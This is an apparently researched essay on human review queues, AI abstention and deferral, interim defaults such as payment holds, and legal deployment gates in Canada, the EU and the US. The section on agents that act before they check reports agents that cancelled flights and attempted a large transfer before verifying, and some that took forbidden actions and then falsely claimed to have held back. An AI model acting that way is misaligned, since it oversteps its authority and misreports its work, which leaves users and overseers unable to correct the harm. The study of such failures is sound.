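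If reviewers can clear 100 cases a day and 110 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a day. After a month a new case waits three days, and after a year it waits more than five weeks. HMRC's open child benefit enquiries accumulated in this way.

A more sensitive model can therefore prolong the harm from every error it makes. Suppose a bank's new fraud model raises the number of flags from 90 a day to 99, and the number of false alarms from 60 to 68. The bank wrongly freezes 13 percent more customers, and each waits a day for a correction instead of a tenth of a day. Each day's false alarms then cause 68 days of waiting in total, compared with six before.

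Delays also depend on how much review times vary. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a fuller formula in which a few very long reviews can delay every case behind them. If every review took the same time, cases would wait half as long for a reviewer as they do in the simple model.

Hiring more reviewers helps, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that it raises capacity linearly at best, while the load can grow at a compound rate. Suppose an organisation can review 100 cases a day at first and hires enough people each month to review five more a day. If cases start at 90 a day and grow by 5 percent a month, the load exceeds capacity in the twelfth month.

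Even a stable queue can be too slow. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, treats passing a case to a human as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can be reversed. A one-day wait may be fine for a suspicious bank transfer but too long for a viral post.

### Deciding which cases to review

When the number of daily cases rises from 98 to 99, the average time to a decision doubles from half a day to a day. The extra case waits one day and each of the others waits half a day longer, so the other 98 cases account for 49 of the 50 extra days of waiting.

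In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) designed a rule that takes this into account for platforms where people can check only a tiny fraction of what users write. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

In the model, the machine has access only to a post's *type*, which is whatever the software can extract from the post, such as a sensitive word. Posts of the same type can still differ in ways only a person would notice. When a post arrives, the machine immediately keeps or removes it and decides whether to send it to a reviewer. The decision to keep or remove the post stands unless a reviewer reverses it.

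Suppose half the posts of some type are threats that each do one unit of harm an hour, and the other half are jokes each worth one unit an hour to their readers. Keeping them all loses an average of half a unit per post per hour, and so does removing them all. This unavoidable hourly loss, r, is therefore 0.5. When the two expected losses differ, the machine picks the action with the smaller loss.

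If the post will have readers for ℓ hours, leaving it to the machine costs r × ℓ over its lifetime. If a reviewer decides after d hours, the loss is only r × d, but the review also delays other posts. Lykouris and Weng estimate that delay from Q, the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Their rule sends a post to review only if:

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here β is a scaling factor, set lower when posts last longer or there are more types. When reviewers become free, they take the oldest post from the type whose queue is longest after adjusting for how quickly they can review each type.

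For example, suppose a new post arrives every hour. Each post has readers for 100 hours and loses one unit an hour until someone reviews it. Reviewers finish one post every two hours on average. With only one type of post, β is 1/√100, or 0.1, so the rule sends a post to review if ten or fewer are waiting.

| Policy | Average loss per post |
|---|---|
| Machine only | 100 |
| Every post goes to review | close to 100 in the long run |
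| Lykouris and Weng's rule | about 60 |
| Ideal: same capacity, no waiting | 50 |

Sending everything to review fails because the queue keeps growing. After about 100 hours, a new post waits so long that its readers are gone before anyone reviews it. Under the rule, half the posts never get a review and lose 100 units each, while the other half wait about 21 hours.

Lykouris and Weng prove a general version of this result. In bad cases, the extra loss over the ideal from machine-only or human-only review grows in proportion to the lifetime of the posts. With their rule, it grows at most with the square root of that lifetime. If the posts in the example lasted 10,000 hours, machine-only review would lose 5,000 units more than the ideal, while their rule would lose about 100 more than the ideal. They also show that, in some settings, no fixed rule for when to send a post to review can avoid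 this square-root growth.

### Why a fixed score threshold does worse

Platforms often remove posts with very high scores, keep those with very low ones, and send the rest to people. This gives people the least certain cases but ignores how long an error would last. Suppose a platform removes all videos of some type, 95 percent of which are harmful. In the same units as for the threats and jokes, r is 0.05. If each video would have viewers for 200 hours, the expected loss from leaving it to the machine is 10 units. For a post that is equally likely to be a threat or a joke but has readers for only ten hours, the expected loss is 5. The rule would therefore allow a queue twice as long for the videos, even though the machine is far more likely to be right about them.

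A fixed threshold also sends the same kinds of posts to review when half the staff are on holiday. In one simulation, Lykouris and Weng gave the platform nine reviewers most of the time and two the rest of the time. Their rule performed close to the ideal, while five policies that didn't account for the queue had much larger losses.

More recent models also adjust to the backlog. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that can either answer a question or pass it to an expert. It should pass the question on only if the expected harm from a wrong answer exceeds the full burden of one more review, including future congestion. In their tests on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could clear each question before the next one arrived, but was essential when they were slower.

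*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) shows that the review queue is most likely to overflow when the model gets worse, which is also when more cases should go to people. A fraud model, for example, may get worse when criminals change their methods. Beyond a certain combination of caseload and unreliability, the paper shows, no rule can keep both the errors and the queue under control. The bank would then need more reviewers, a better model, or fewer interim actions.

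The machine also has to learn r from the reviewers' decisions, which creates a version of the selective labels problem. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, reviewers are so busy with ambiguous text posts that they never get to a new type of video. The platform gets no reviews of these videos and leaves them all up, though 95 percent are harmful. Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue for types of posts on which the machine has too little data. The queue holds one post at a time, which reviewers always take first.

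The model also assumes that a mistake does the same harm in every hour of a post's life. This assumption fits viral posts poorly because they spread mostly in their first minutes, though a platform could partly correct for this by using a shorter lifetime in the model. It fits a frozen account better, unless rent falls due while the account is frozen.

### Do reviewers see the truth?

Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer always discovers whether a post is harmful. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, and Wang and Rachev include no cost for reviewers' mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly approves a freeze, the customer waits for another review, so the time to correction depends on the accuracy of reviews as well as their speed.

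Suppose 90 cases a day reach a team that can review 100, and reviewers catch only half of the wrongful freezes. The other half last 90 days, until an outside body overturns them. The average time to correction is then about 45 days, almost all of it due to the errors the reviewers missed.

If reviewers spend 10 percent longer on each case, their capacity falls to about 91 cases a day, and the average time to a decision rises from a tenth of a day to more than a day. But if the extra care lets them catch 60 percent of the errors, the average time to correction falls to about 37 days. A manager who looked only at the queue would see delay increase elevenfold and would tell reviewers to work faster.

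Busy reviewers may rush even without being told to. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when a queue is long, it makes sense for a reviewer to check fewer of the machine's outputs and spend less time on each, because every minute spent on one case delays the others. The missed errors then create extra work later. This result comes from a model, not from observing reviewers.

### Deferring to the machine

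*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion instead of looking for evidence and thinking it through. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) cites a 2012 review of 74 papers that found this bias in many fields. The bias is more likely when people have too much to do or find the machine's output hard to check, so a long review queue may make it worse. Having too little to do can also increase it.

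In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience became significantly less accurate. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes this study in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

However, three Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants in total found no automation bias. Participants decided which teachers' contracts to renew, using a written evaluation and a numerical prediction. They were no more likely to follow the prediction if they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. In the third experiment, civil servants followed the algorithm less, perhaps because of a recent scandal over the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm. But in the second experiment, participants relied more on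 a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. So reviewers who are generally sceptical of an algorithm can still believe it when it confirms a prejudice.

Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that automation bias may still appear once officials are used to AI and have no recent scandal in mind. That is plausible, but the Dutch results show that organisations have to measure the bias instead of assuming it is present.

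Agreement rates alone don't measure how well reviewers catch errors. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. If VioGén was right 95 percent of the time, the officers may have corrected every error, or they may have approved almost every recommendation without thinking.

A better test is to include some cases with known errors and count how many reviewers catch. Airports do this by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and telling screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. An appeals office could do the same with invented accounts, though each test case would use some review capacity.

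### What reviewers need

The EDPS lists four conditions for effective human oversight, taken from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues:

- the system gives reviewers a way to intervene and override it
- reviewers have the information they need to judge its decisions
- they have real authority to override it
- their intentions fit the job, which includes protecting the people affected

The EDPS adds that reviewers need enough time. Its examples show how a review can fail when one condition is missing. In Poland, employment advisers could formally change the category that an algorithm gave a jobseeker, but some managers discouraged or forbade it. Many advisers were also overworked and poorly trained. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find supposed overpayments, staff were responsible for checking the debt notices, but many approved them without a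 proper check, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices sent.

Well-meaning reviewers can also put their employer's interests first. The European Commission's research centre gave 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. They were no more likely to follow the fair one, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness. If a bank loses far more from a missed fraud than from a wrongful freeze, asking its reviewers to be careful probably won't be enough.

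In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that many of these failures start earlier, because policymakers require a human without saying what the person is for. They identify nine possible roles: correcting errors, taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected, taking responsibility, representing human values, slowing the process down, preserving a human job, and helping people use the system.

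These roles need different staff and different amounts of time. Someone who corrects errors needs access to evidence and a caseload small enough to examine it. Someone who explains a decision to a frightened customer needs patience and a phone, and may not make the decision more accurate. If an office hires people to take responsibility and gives them 30 seconds per case, they will probably take the blame for errors without correcting many of them. Crootof and colleagues warn that a badly designed mix of people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", for example when slow humans delay a fast system without fixing its mistakes.

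### Can AI review the appeals?

AI could shorten the queue by preparing appeals for a person or by deciding them itself.

When a person still has to check the AI's result, the time saved depends on the total staff time per appeal, including later work to fix mistakes. Suppose 120 appeals arrive each day and staff can handle 100 without AI. If an appeal takes 40 percent less staff time with AI, the office has to use AI for at least about 42 percent of appeals to stop the backlog from growing. If checking and rework take as much time as handling the appeal manually, using more AI won't help.

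A lower average can still mean a longer wait. Suppose every appeal takes ten minutes without AI. With AI, 19 in 20 take five minutes, while the twentieth goes wrong and takes 90. Average staff time falls to 9.25 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo's formula gives these waits before a reviewer starts:

| How full the manual queue is | Average wait without AI | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 minutes | 115 minutes |
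| 99% | 495 minutes | 252 minutes |

The occasional 90-minute appeal makes the moderately busy office slower. In the nearly full office, the small saving in average time matters more because it adds spare capacity where there is almost none. AI assistance is therefore most useful to the offices with the longest queues, provided it saves staff time.

Letting AI decide appeals without a person can remove nearly all of the wait, but it shortens the time to correction only when the AI decides correctly. Meta closed some appeals within minutes, and the users remained locked out.

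The main danger of having a second AI system review appeals is that it repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose a platform bans 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. An AI reviewer decides 90 percent of the appeals correctly. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first system, it restores 900 of the 1,000 innocent users. If 800 of its 1,000 errors involve innocent users, it restores only 200. Its overall accuracy is 90 percent in both cases, so the platform has to measure how often the reviewer catches the first system's errors.

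The errors will match most closely when the same model is given the same evidence and instructions. A different model may help, but two models can still make the same mistake if they were trained on the same past decisions or if the file contains a false fact. If a travel record wrongly shows that a mother never returned to Britain, a reviewer who reads it correctly will still conclude that she is abroad.

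New evidence is therefore more valuable than a second opinion on the old evidence. HMRC's payroll check cleared thousands of claimants without a clever model because it used records that the original match had left out. An AI reviewer could likewise ask a banned user for an explanation, read a bank statement, or check whether someone had recently taken over the account. It should also reach its own view before seeing the first system's score. The EDPS recommends considering the same precaution for human reviewers.

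An office can also limit what AI may decide alone. Suppose it lets the AI grant appeals but has it send any it doesn't grant to a person. If the AI grants 30 of the 120 daily appeals, staff receive the remaining 90, and the average time to a decision is a tenth of a day instead of growing forever. But some fraudsters will get their accounts back, so this approach works best where a mistaken reinstatement does little harm or the office can quickly undo it.

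If the AI may also reject appeals, human reviewers should recheck a random sample of the rejections. The EDPS warns that sampling happens after the harm and doesn't help people whose cases aren't sampled. So when reviewers find a common mistake in the sample, the office should reopen every similar rejection, and it needs enough spare review capacity to do so.

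## When should a model abstain, and what should happen while the case waits?

A model can also abstain by giving no decision and passing the case to someone or something else. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should do this. According to *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Chow's rule is that the classifier should abstain whenever its chance of error exceeds the harm of abstaining divided by the harm of an error. If abstaining is a tenth as harmful as an error, the classifier should abstain whenever it is less than 90 percent sure.

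Chow's rule penalises every refusal equally, regardless of who receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that the person who receives the case may do worse than the model. They imagine a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the model has a 30 percent chance of error on such a melanoma and the doctor has a 40 percent chance (invented figures), the model should answer even though it is unsure.

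Their alternative, *learning to defer*, trains the model to reduce the whole system's errors, counting its own on the cases it keeps and the reviewer's on the cases it passes on. They proved that this method becomes Chow-style refusal when the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case.

Reviewers may also decide differently because they know the AI has abstained. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of acute breathing failure. An AI estimated the likelihood of three possible causes. For half the clinicians, it withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to them. The table covers only the causes for which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

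| | No AI | AI shows its prediction | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstaining removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones, which may be more harmful in this illness. Clinicians may have taken an abstention as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, so experience may help, but the study was too small to establish that.

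### Adding the wait

Neither Chow's rule nor learning to defer, in its basic form, considers what happens to the person while the reviewer decides. In the frozen-account example, the bank now has three choices. It can pay, freeze the account for the ten days that a correction usually takes, or hold the payment for a one-day review. The review costs £10 in staff time, and the hold costs an honest customer £20. If the reviewer is always right and p is the probability of fraud, the expected costs are:

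pay: £1,000 × p

freeze for ten days: £400 × (1 − p)

refer: £10 + £20 × (1 − p)

Referral is cheaper than paying when p is above about 2.9 percent, and cheaper than the freeze when p is below about 97.4 percent. The bank should therefore refer every payment it isn't nearly certain about. That range shrinks as the review gets slower:

| Time to review | Cost of the hold to an honest customer | Referral is the cheapest choice when p is |
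|---|---|---|
| 1 day | £20 | 2.9% to 97.4% |
| 4 days | £80 | 8.3% to 96.9% |
| 6 days | £320 | 25.0% to 87.5% |
| 10 days | £400 | never |

With a ten-day review, referral costs £10 more than the freeze, because the customer goes without the money for just as long. Letting the payment through during the review would cost the bank £10 more than simply paying, because the thief would have the £1,000 long before the reviewer looked.

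A slow review can still be useful if the interim default is mild. Suppose the bank holds only the suspicious payment, and this costs an honest customer £5 a day but still stops the whole fraud. Referral is then the cheapest choice for any p between 5.7 and 97.1 percent, even if the review takes ten days. So abstention helps only if the review is quick or the interim default is mild.

Reviewers' mistakes also narrow the range. If the one-day reviewer gets one case in ten wrong in either direction, some honest customers stay frozen for the full ten days and some thieves get paid. Referral is then the cheapest choice only between about 7 and 75 percent. The £10 also leaves out congestion, the delay that each referral adds for everyone behind it in the queue.

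### Choosing the interim default

Most interim defaults lie somewhere between doing nothing and taking the full action. A bank can hold one payment, a court can release someone with conditions, and a platform can attach a temporary label. Suppose such a measure does a share *a* of the harm that the full action would do to an innocent person, and prevents a share *b* of the loss that the full action would prevent. Its expected cost is:

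a × H × (1 − p) + (1 − b) × M × p

Here H is the harm of wrongly taking the full action and M is the loss from wrongly doing nothing. Comparing the partial measure with the two extremes shows that it is the best choice for some values of p only if *b* is greater than *a*, meaning that it keeps a larger share of the protection than of the harm.

If holding the single payment stops only 70 percent of the fraud, because the thief can use the rest of the account, it still passes this test easily, since it does an eighth of the harm of a ten-day freeze (£50 instead of £400). Including the £10 review, the hold is the cheapest choice when p is between 8 and about 52 percent. Above that, the bank should freeze the account. A label on a post containing a home address fails the test because it prevents almost none of the harm.

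In a pretrial case, a judge might release someone with a GPS monitor. Suppose, using invented figures, that monitoring does a tenth of the harm of detention and prevents half of what detention would prevent, and that a needless detention is as bad as a wrongful release. Monitoring is then the best choice when the risk is between about 17 and 64 percent. If the only options were release and detention, the judge would have to start detaining people at 50 percent. The danger is that judges will also order monitors for people below 17 percent, whom they would otherwise have released without conditions.

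Courts have an advantage when a model abstains because a judge can take over the case at once. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) outlines a scoring method that would attach an error rate to every prediction and leave the decision to the judge if the uncertainty was too high. If the judge decides at the same hearing, the abstention adds no wait. If it leads to a second hearing a week later, someone has to decide whether to detain or release the defendant until then.

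An organisation can also fall back on its existing policy. Sawarni and colleagues developed a method that looks for decision rules that perform almost equally well on past data. When those rules disagree about a person, the method abstains and the person gets whatever the old policy would have given them. The organisation adopts the combined policy only if a test on separate data shows, with high confidence, that it beats the old one.

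In more than 2,000 simulated trials, the method adopted a worse policy at most 5 percent of the time. It found improvements more often than the alternatives when there were at least 1,000 past cases, but a simpler method did better with 500 or fewer.

The guarantee protects people only as well as the old policy does. If a benefit office normally stops payments as soon as a database match appears, falling back on that practice will keep producing the same false alarms. The office should first ask whether the old policy is acceptable for someone who has to wait under it.

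### Decide, defer or deviate

In the United States, nearly 30 percent of the kidneys recovered from dead donors are not transplanted. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in a set order, and it deteriorates while they look for a recipient. They can offer a hard-to-place kidney out of sequence, but this bypasses higher-priority patients.

In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) describe a program they built to advise on this choice. It estimates the chance that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers treated leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue as twice as bad as needlessly bypassing the queue. By the same reasoning as for the action threshold, a kidney should be offered out of sequence if its chance of early acceptance is below two thirds.

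The program uses two sets of readable rules, each of which gives a 99 percent confidence interval for that chance. A rule set recommends an action only if its whole interval is on one side of two thirds. It recommends keeping the kidney in the queue if the interval is 92 to 94 percent, and removing it if the interval is 3 to 7 percent. If the interval is 49 to 71 percent, the rule set abstains.

This differs from Chow's rule. If the chance of early acceptance is known to be between 58 and 62 percent, any prediction about that kidney will often be wrong. But sending it out of sequence is the better choice across the whole interval, so passing the case to a reviewer is useful only if the reviewer has information the program lacks.

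The program made a recommendation for 93.5 percent of 21,574 test kidneys and deferred the rest. The study used a more complex model in place of the human reviewer, so it doesn't show how well specialists would handle the deferred cases. Accuracy here means correctly predicting what happened to the kidney.

| Verdict of the two rule sets | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of the complex model |
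|---|---|---|---|
| Both recommend the same action | 79.4% | 85% | 85% |
| Only one recommends an action | 14.2% | 58% | 66% |
| Both abstain, or they conflict | 6.5% | deferred | 70% |

The program did worst on kidneys for which only one rule set made a recommendation, yet it acted on all of them. The complex model also did worse on them than on the deferred kidneys. Deferring them too would have been more cautious, but it would have more than tripled the number of reviews.

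The third option, *deviate*, is for cases where past decisions may have been wrong. An AI agent compared 113 of the rules with medical research. It suggested keeping 62, sending 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of the eight concerned kidneys with acute injury, which recent studies suggest can do well after transplant. The researchers had told the agent to prioritise such injuries, so it didn't discover this pattern independently. But checking 113 rules is far more practical than checking 21,574 kidneys, and correcting one rule can change many later decisions.

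The program's cost formula doesn't include the time a review takes. This is a serious omission for a deteriorating organ, because a slightly more accurate expert who takes several hours could leave the patient worse off. A sensible interim default would be to keep offering the kidney in sequence while the expert considers it.

### Asking a question first

Sometimes another piece of evidence would be more useful than a human review. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three language models 50 synthetic medical cases, showing each case with 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the evidence. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more item of evidence, or defer to a clinician. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. The choice of model can therefore determine whether a patient gets a diagnosis immediately or has to wait.

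Qwen 3.8, the model that requested more information most often, also did so in half the cases where it already had everything. It went on to make a diagnosis 68 percent of the time when it could choose the extra item, compared with 57 percent when it got a random one. That difference was inconclusive, and the chosen items didn't reliably increase the rate of correct diagnoses. Requesting information is a good use of waiting time only if the answer improves the decision, rather than just making the model more likely to give a diagnosis.

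### Agents that act before they check

AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools, may have to decide whether to stop in the middle of a task. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. If the agent cancels first and then finds no seat, the traveller will have no flight, even if the agent admits its mistake.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair were almost identical, but one contained a single reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting records. To pass a pair, a model had to decline or ask for clarification on that task and complete the other, so a model that always acted or always refused would score zero.

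The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have completed but abstained correctly in only 59.1 percent of those they should have declined. They abstained correctly no more often when the task involved an action that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file (58.5 percent), than when it only involved reporting information (61.8 percent).

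Many failures occurred even though the agent had the information it needed to stop. When the reason to stop appeared during the task, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had already returned that information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In 2.6 percent of the tasks that called for abstention, the agent took the forbidden action and then claimed to have held back. These false claims are especially dangerous because they leave the user with no reason to start undoing the action.

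Stronger models have come out since this test, and abstention had already improved by 13 percentage points across generations of Claude and 22 across generations of Gemini. But newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks and worse at abstaining. In the test, a model that solved one task in a pair was also, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the other. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable agent will abstain when it should.

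The software around the agent can block any irreversible action until a required check has succeeded, which is safer than relying on the agent's judgment alone. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, in which a checkpoint stops the agent if it lacks a clear instruction, a verified fact or the authority to act. For the traveller, the software would only need to stop the agent from cancelling the old seat before it has reserved the new one.

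### Asking for help before an irreparable mistake

Most learning algorithms improve by trying actions and observing the results, which is a dangerous way to learn which actions are irreversible. Suppose an agent faces two untried buttons, one of which leads to lasting success and the other to lasting disaster. It can press only once and can't work out which is which from anything it observes, so it has to ask someone.

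*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. If each of 1,000 decisions is 99.9 percent safe, the chance of getting through all of them is about 37 percent. The agent therefore has to keep its total risk down, not just its average error rate.

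Their first result is discouraging. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided every one. The agent can do better if two conditions hold:

- What the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the possible loss of safety grows at most in proportion to the difference between them.
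- The mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes aren't catastrophic.

The agent then asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it has learned. Over time, both its added risk relative to the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks for help approach zero.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended this to agents that must also do a job well in a world where each action affects what happens next and nobody can reset it. They proved that such an agent's average performance can approach the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often.

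These results show that an agent can learn safely without constant supervision, but the learning may be far too slow in practice. In the 2025 proof, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Halving the average shortfall allowed by the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about four million times as many with ten. Real agents may learn much faster than this worst case, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

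The theory also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A surgeon standing beside a surgical robot might answer in time, but a benefit office with a three-week backlog can't. If help comes late, the agent needs something safe to do in the meantime, but in some situations every option, including doing nothing, causes irreparable harm. The mentor's errors can also carry over to the agent, because the agent is only trying to match the mentor.

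### When the model is confidently wrong

A model can abstain at the right time only if its confidence reflects its accuracy. Suppose the bank's software gives a group of payments a 1 percent chance of fraud when the true figure is 5 percent. The bank pays them all because 1 percent is below the 2.9 percent threshold for referral, and it loses an average of £50 on each, when referring them would have cost £29 each.

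Language models often overstate their confidence when asked for it, according to research described in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). Medical models may also answer when they should abstain. In a small sample in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), human annotators thought a clinician would have deferred or sought more information on 38 of 49 questions, but the model abstained on only five of those 38.

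Developers can correct a model's confidence by comparing it with actual results, but the correction may stop working when the data change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images and found that, on clean images, declining the least confident 10 percent of cases made the remaining answers more accurate. That gain fell to zero as the researchers added distortions such as cloud or motion blur, and for the most overconfident models, declining cases made the remaining answers less accurate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found a similar weakening in several tests, including one on cancer images from a different hospital system.

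This failure is particularly awkward because abstention is supposed to protect people in unfamiliar situations. An organisation therefore needs a separate alarm for cases that differ from those the model learned from. If criminals start using a new kind of account, the bank could review all payments to such accounts, whatever their scores, until it knows how well the software handles them.

The selective labels problem can make misplaced confidence last, since reviewers never correct the cases that the model doesn't refer to them. To address this, Saketos and colleagues have their system assume the lowest plausible accuracy for each level of confidence, so it refers many cases at first and fewer as the reviewers' answers come in. This is a sensible way to start if there are enough reviewers for the first few weeks.

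### Who has to wait

Abstention can also burden some groups unfairly, because a model is often less certain about groups that were rare in its training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that women and people from racialised communities may therefore have their cases sent to an unaided judge more often, and that whether this helps them depends on the judge. Madras and colleagues conclude that if the reviewer is biased against a group, a less biased model should pass on fewer of that group's cases.

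*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that abstaining can improve a model's average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested an income-prediction model that declined its least certain cases. The widest gap in the model's miss rates was still 40 percentage points, between white men and black women. A version that also declined predictions with a high risk of unfairness cut the widest gap to 20 points.

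Even a perfect reviewer doesn't remove the inequality, because people still have to wait. Suppose a bank refers 2 percent of honest payments from one group of customers and 6 percent from another, and reviewers clear them all within a day. Every final decision is correct, so an accuracy report would show no difference between the groups, but the second group's payments are held three times as often. The bank would notice only if it compared referral rates and waiting times by group. Making the model decide more of the second group's cases itself would reduce their waiting but cause more errors. A faster review or a milder hold would reduce the burden without adding errors, and would help the second group most.

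## What should a system have to show before it may act ahead of review?

An organisation that has chosen a mild interim default must still decide whether software may impose it by itself. A *deployment gate* is a condition that a system must meet before it may take a given kind of action. Several governments already have such rules, and some governments take into account how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can undo them.

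### What the law requires, and when

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments. In the EU, the AI Act regulates high-risk systems, and Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is also relevant. In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 set minimum practices for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI.

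| Rule | Before the decision takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive (2023 text) | Published impact assessment and bias testing; for the riskiest systems, senior approval and a human final decision | Explanation, monitoring and a way to challenge the decision |
| EU AI Act | A design that people can oversee; for some biometric matches, confirmation by two people | Power to reverse an output or stop the system |
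| GDPR, Article 22 | A legal basis for deciding without a person | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| US memorandum | Testing and an impact assessment | Monitoring, human review and appeals |

Canada's directive sorts decisions into four levels. In the 2023 text, Level I decisions often have effects that are "reversible and brief", while Level IV effects are often "irreversible and perpetual". Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The government has since amended the directive, but Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026) keeps the four levels and still ties human involvement to them. A consultation draft, Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments record complaints and human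 overrides and ensure people can challenge decisions in good time.

The directive covers fixed rules and simple statistics as well as machine learning, so it would apply to a data match like the one Britain's tax authority, HMRC, used for child benefit. But the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays Canada's child benefit, among the excluded institutions.

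When the European Commission adds new uses to the EU AI Act's high-risk list, *Article 7* requires it to consider how easily people can correct or reverse a system's outcomes. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also consider whether the law already offers effective redress, but claims for damages don't count. Under both rules, paying someone later is different from restoring their position. The Commission uses these rules to draw up a list, not to test whether a particular office can correct its mistakes.

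The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* prohibits anyone from acting on a system's identification of a person from biometric data, such as a face, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This comes close to what Angela Lipps needed before her arrest in Tennessee, but two people comparing the same similar faces may make the same mistake. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work, according to Mishcon de Reya, a law firm. The exception therefore covers police work, where a false match can put someone in jail.

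These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

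It is also unclear how regulators will check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that tests will range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that a reviewer has an override button without showing that the reviewer ever catches an error. Koulu warns in *Proceduralizing control and discretion* that oversight can become an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone.

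Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Official guidelines describe such decisions as made "without human involvement", according to IAPP's *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?*. An organisation might therefore hope to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision.

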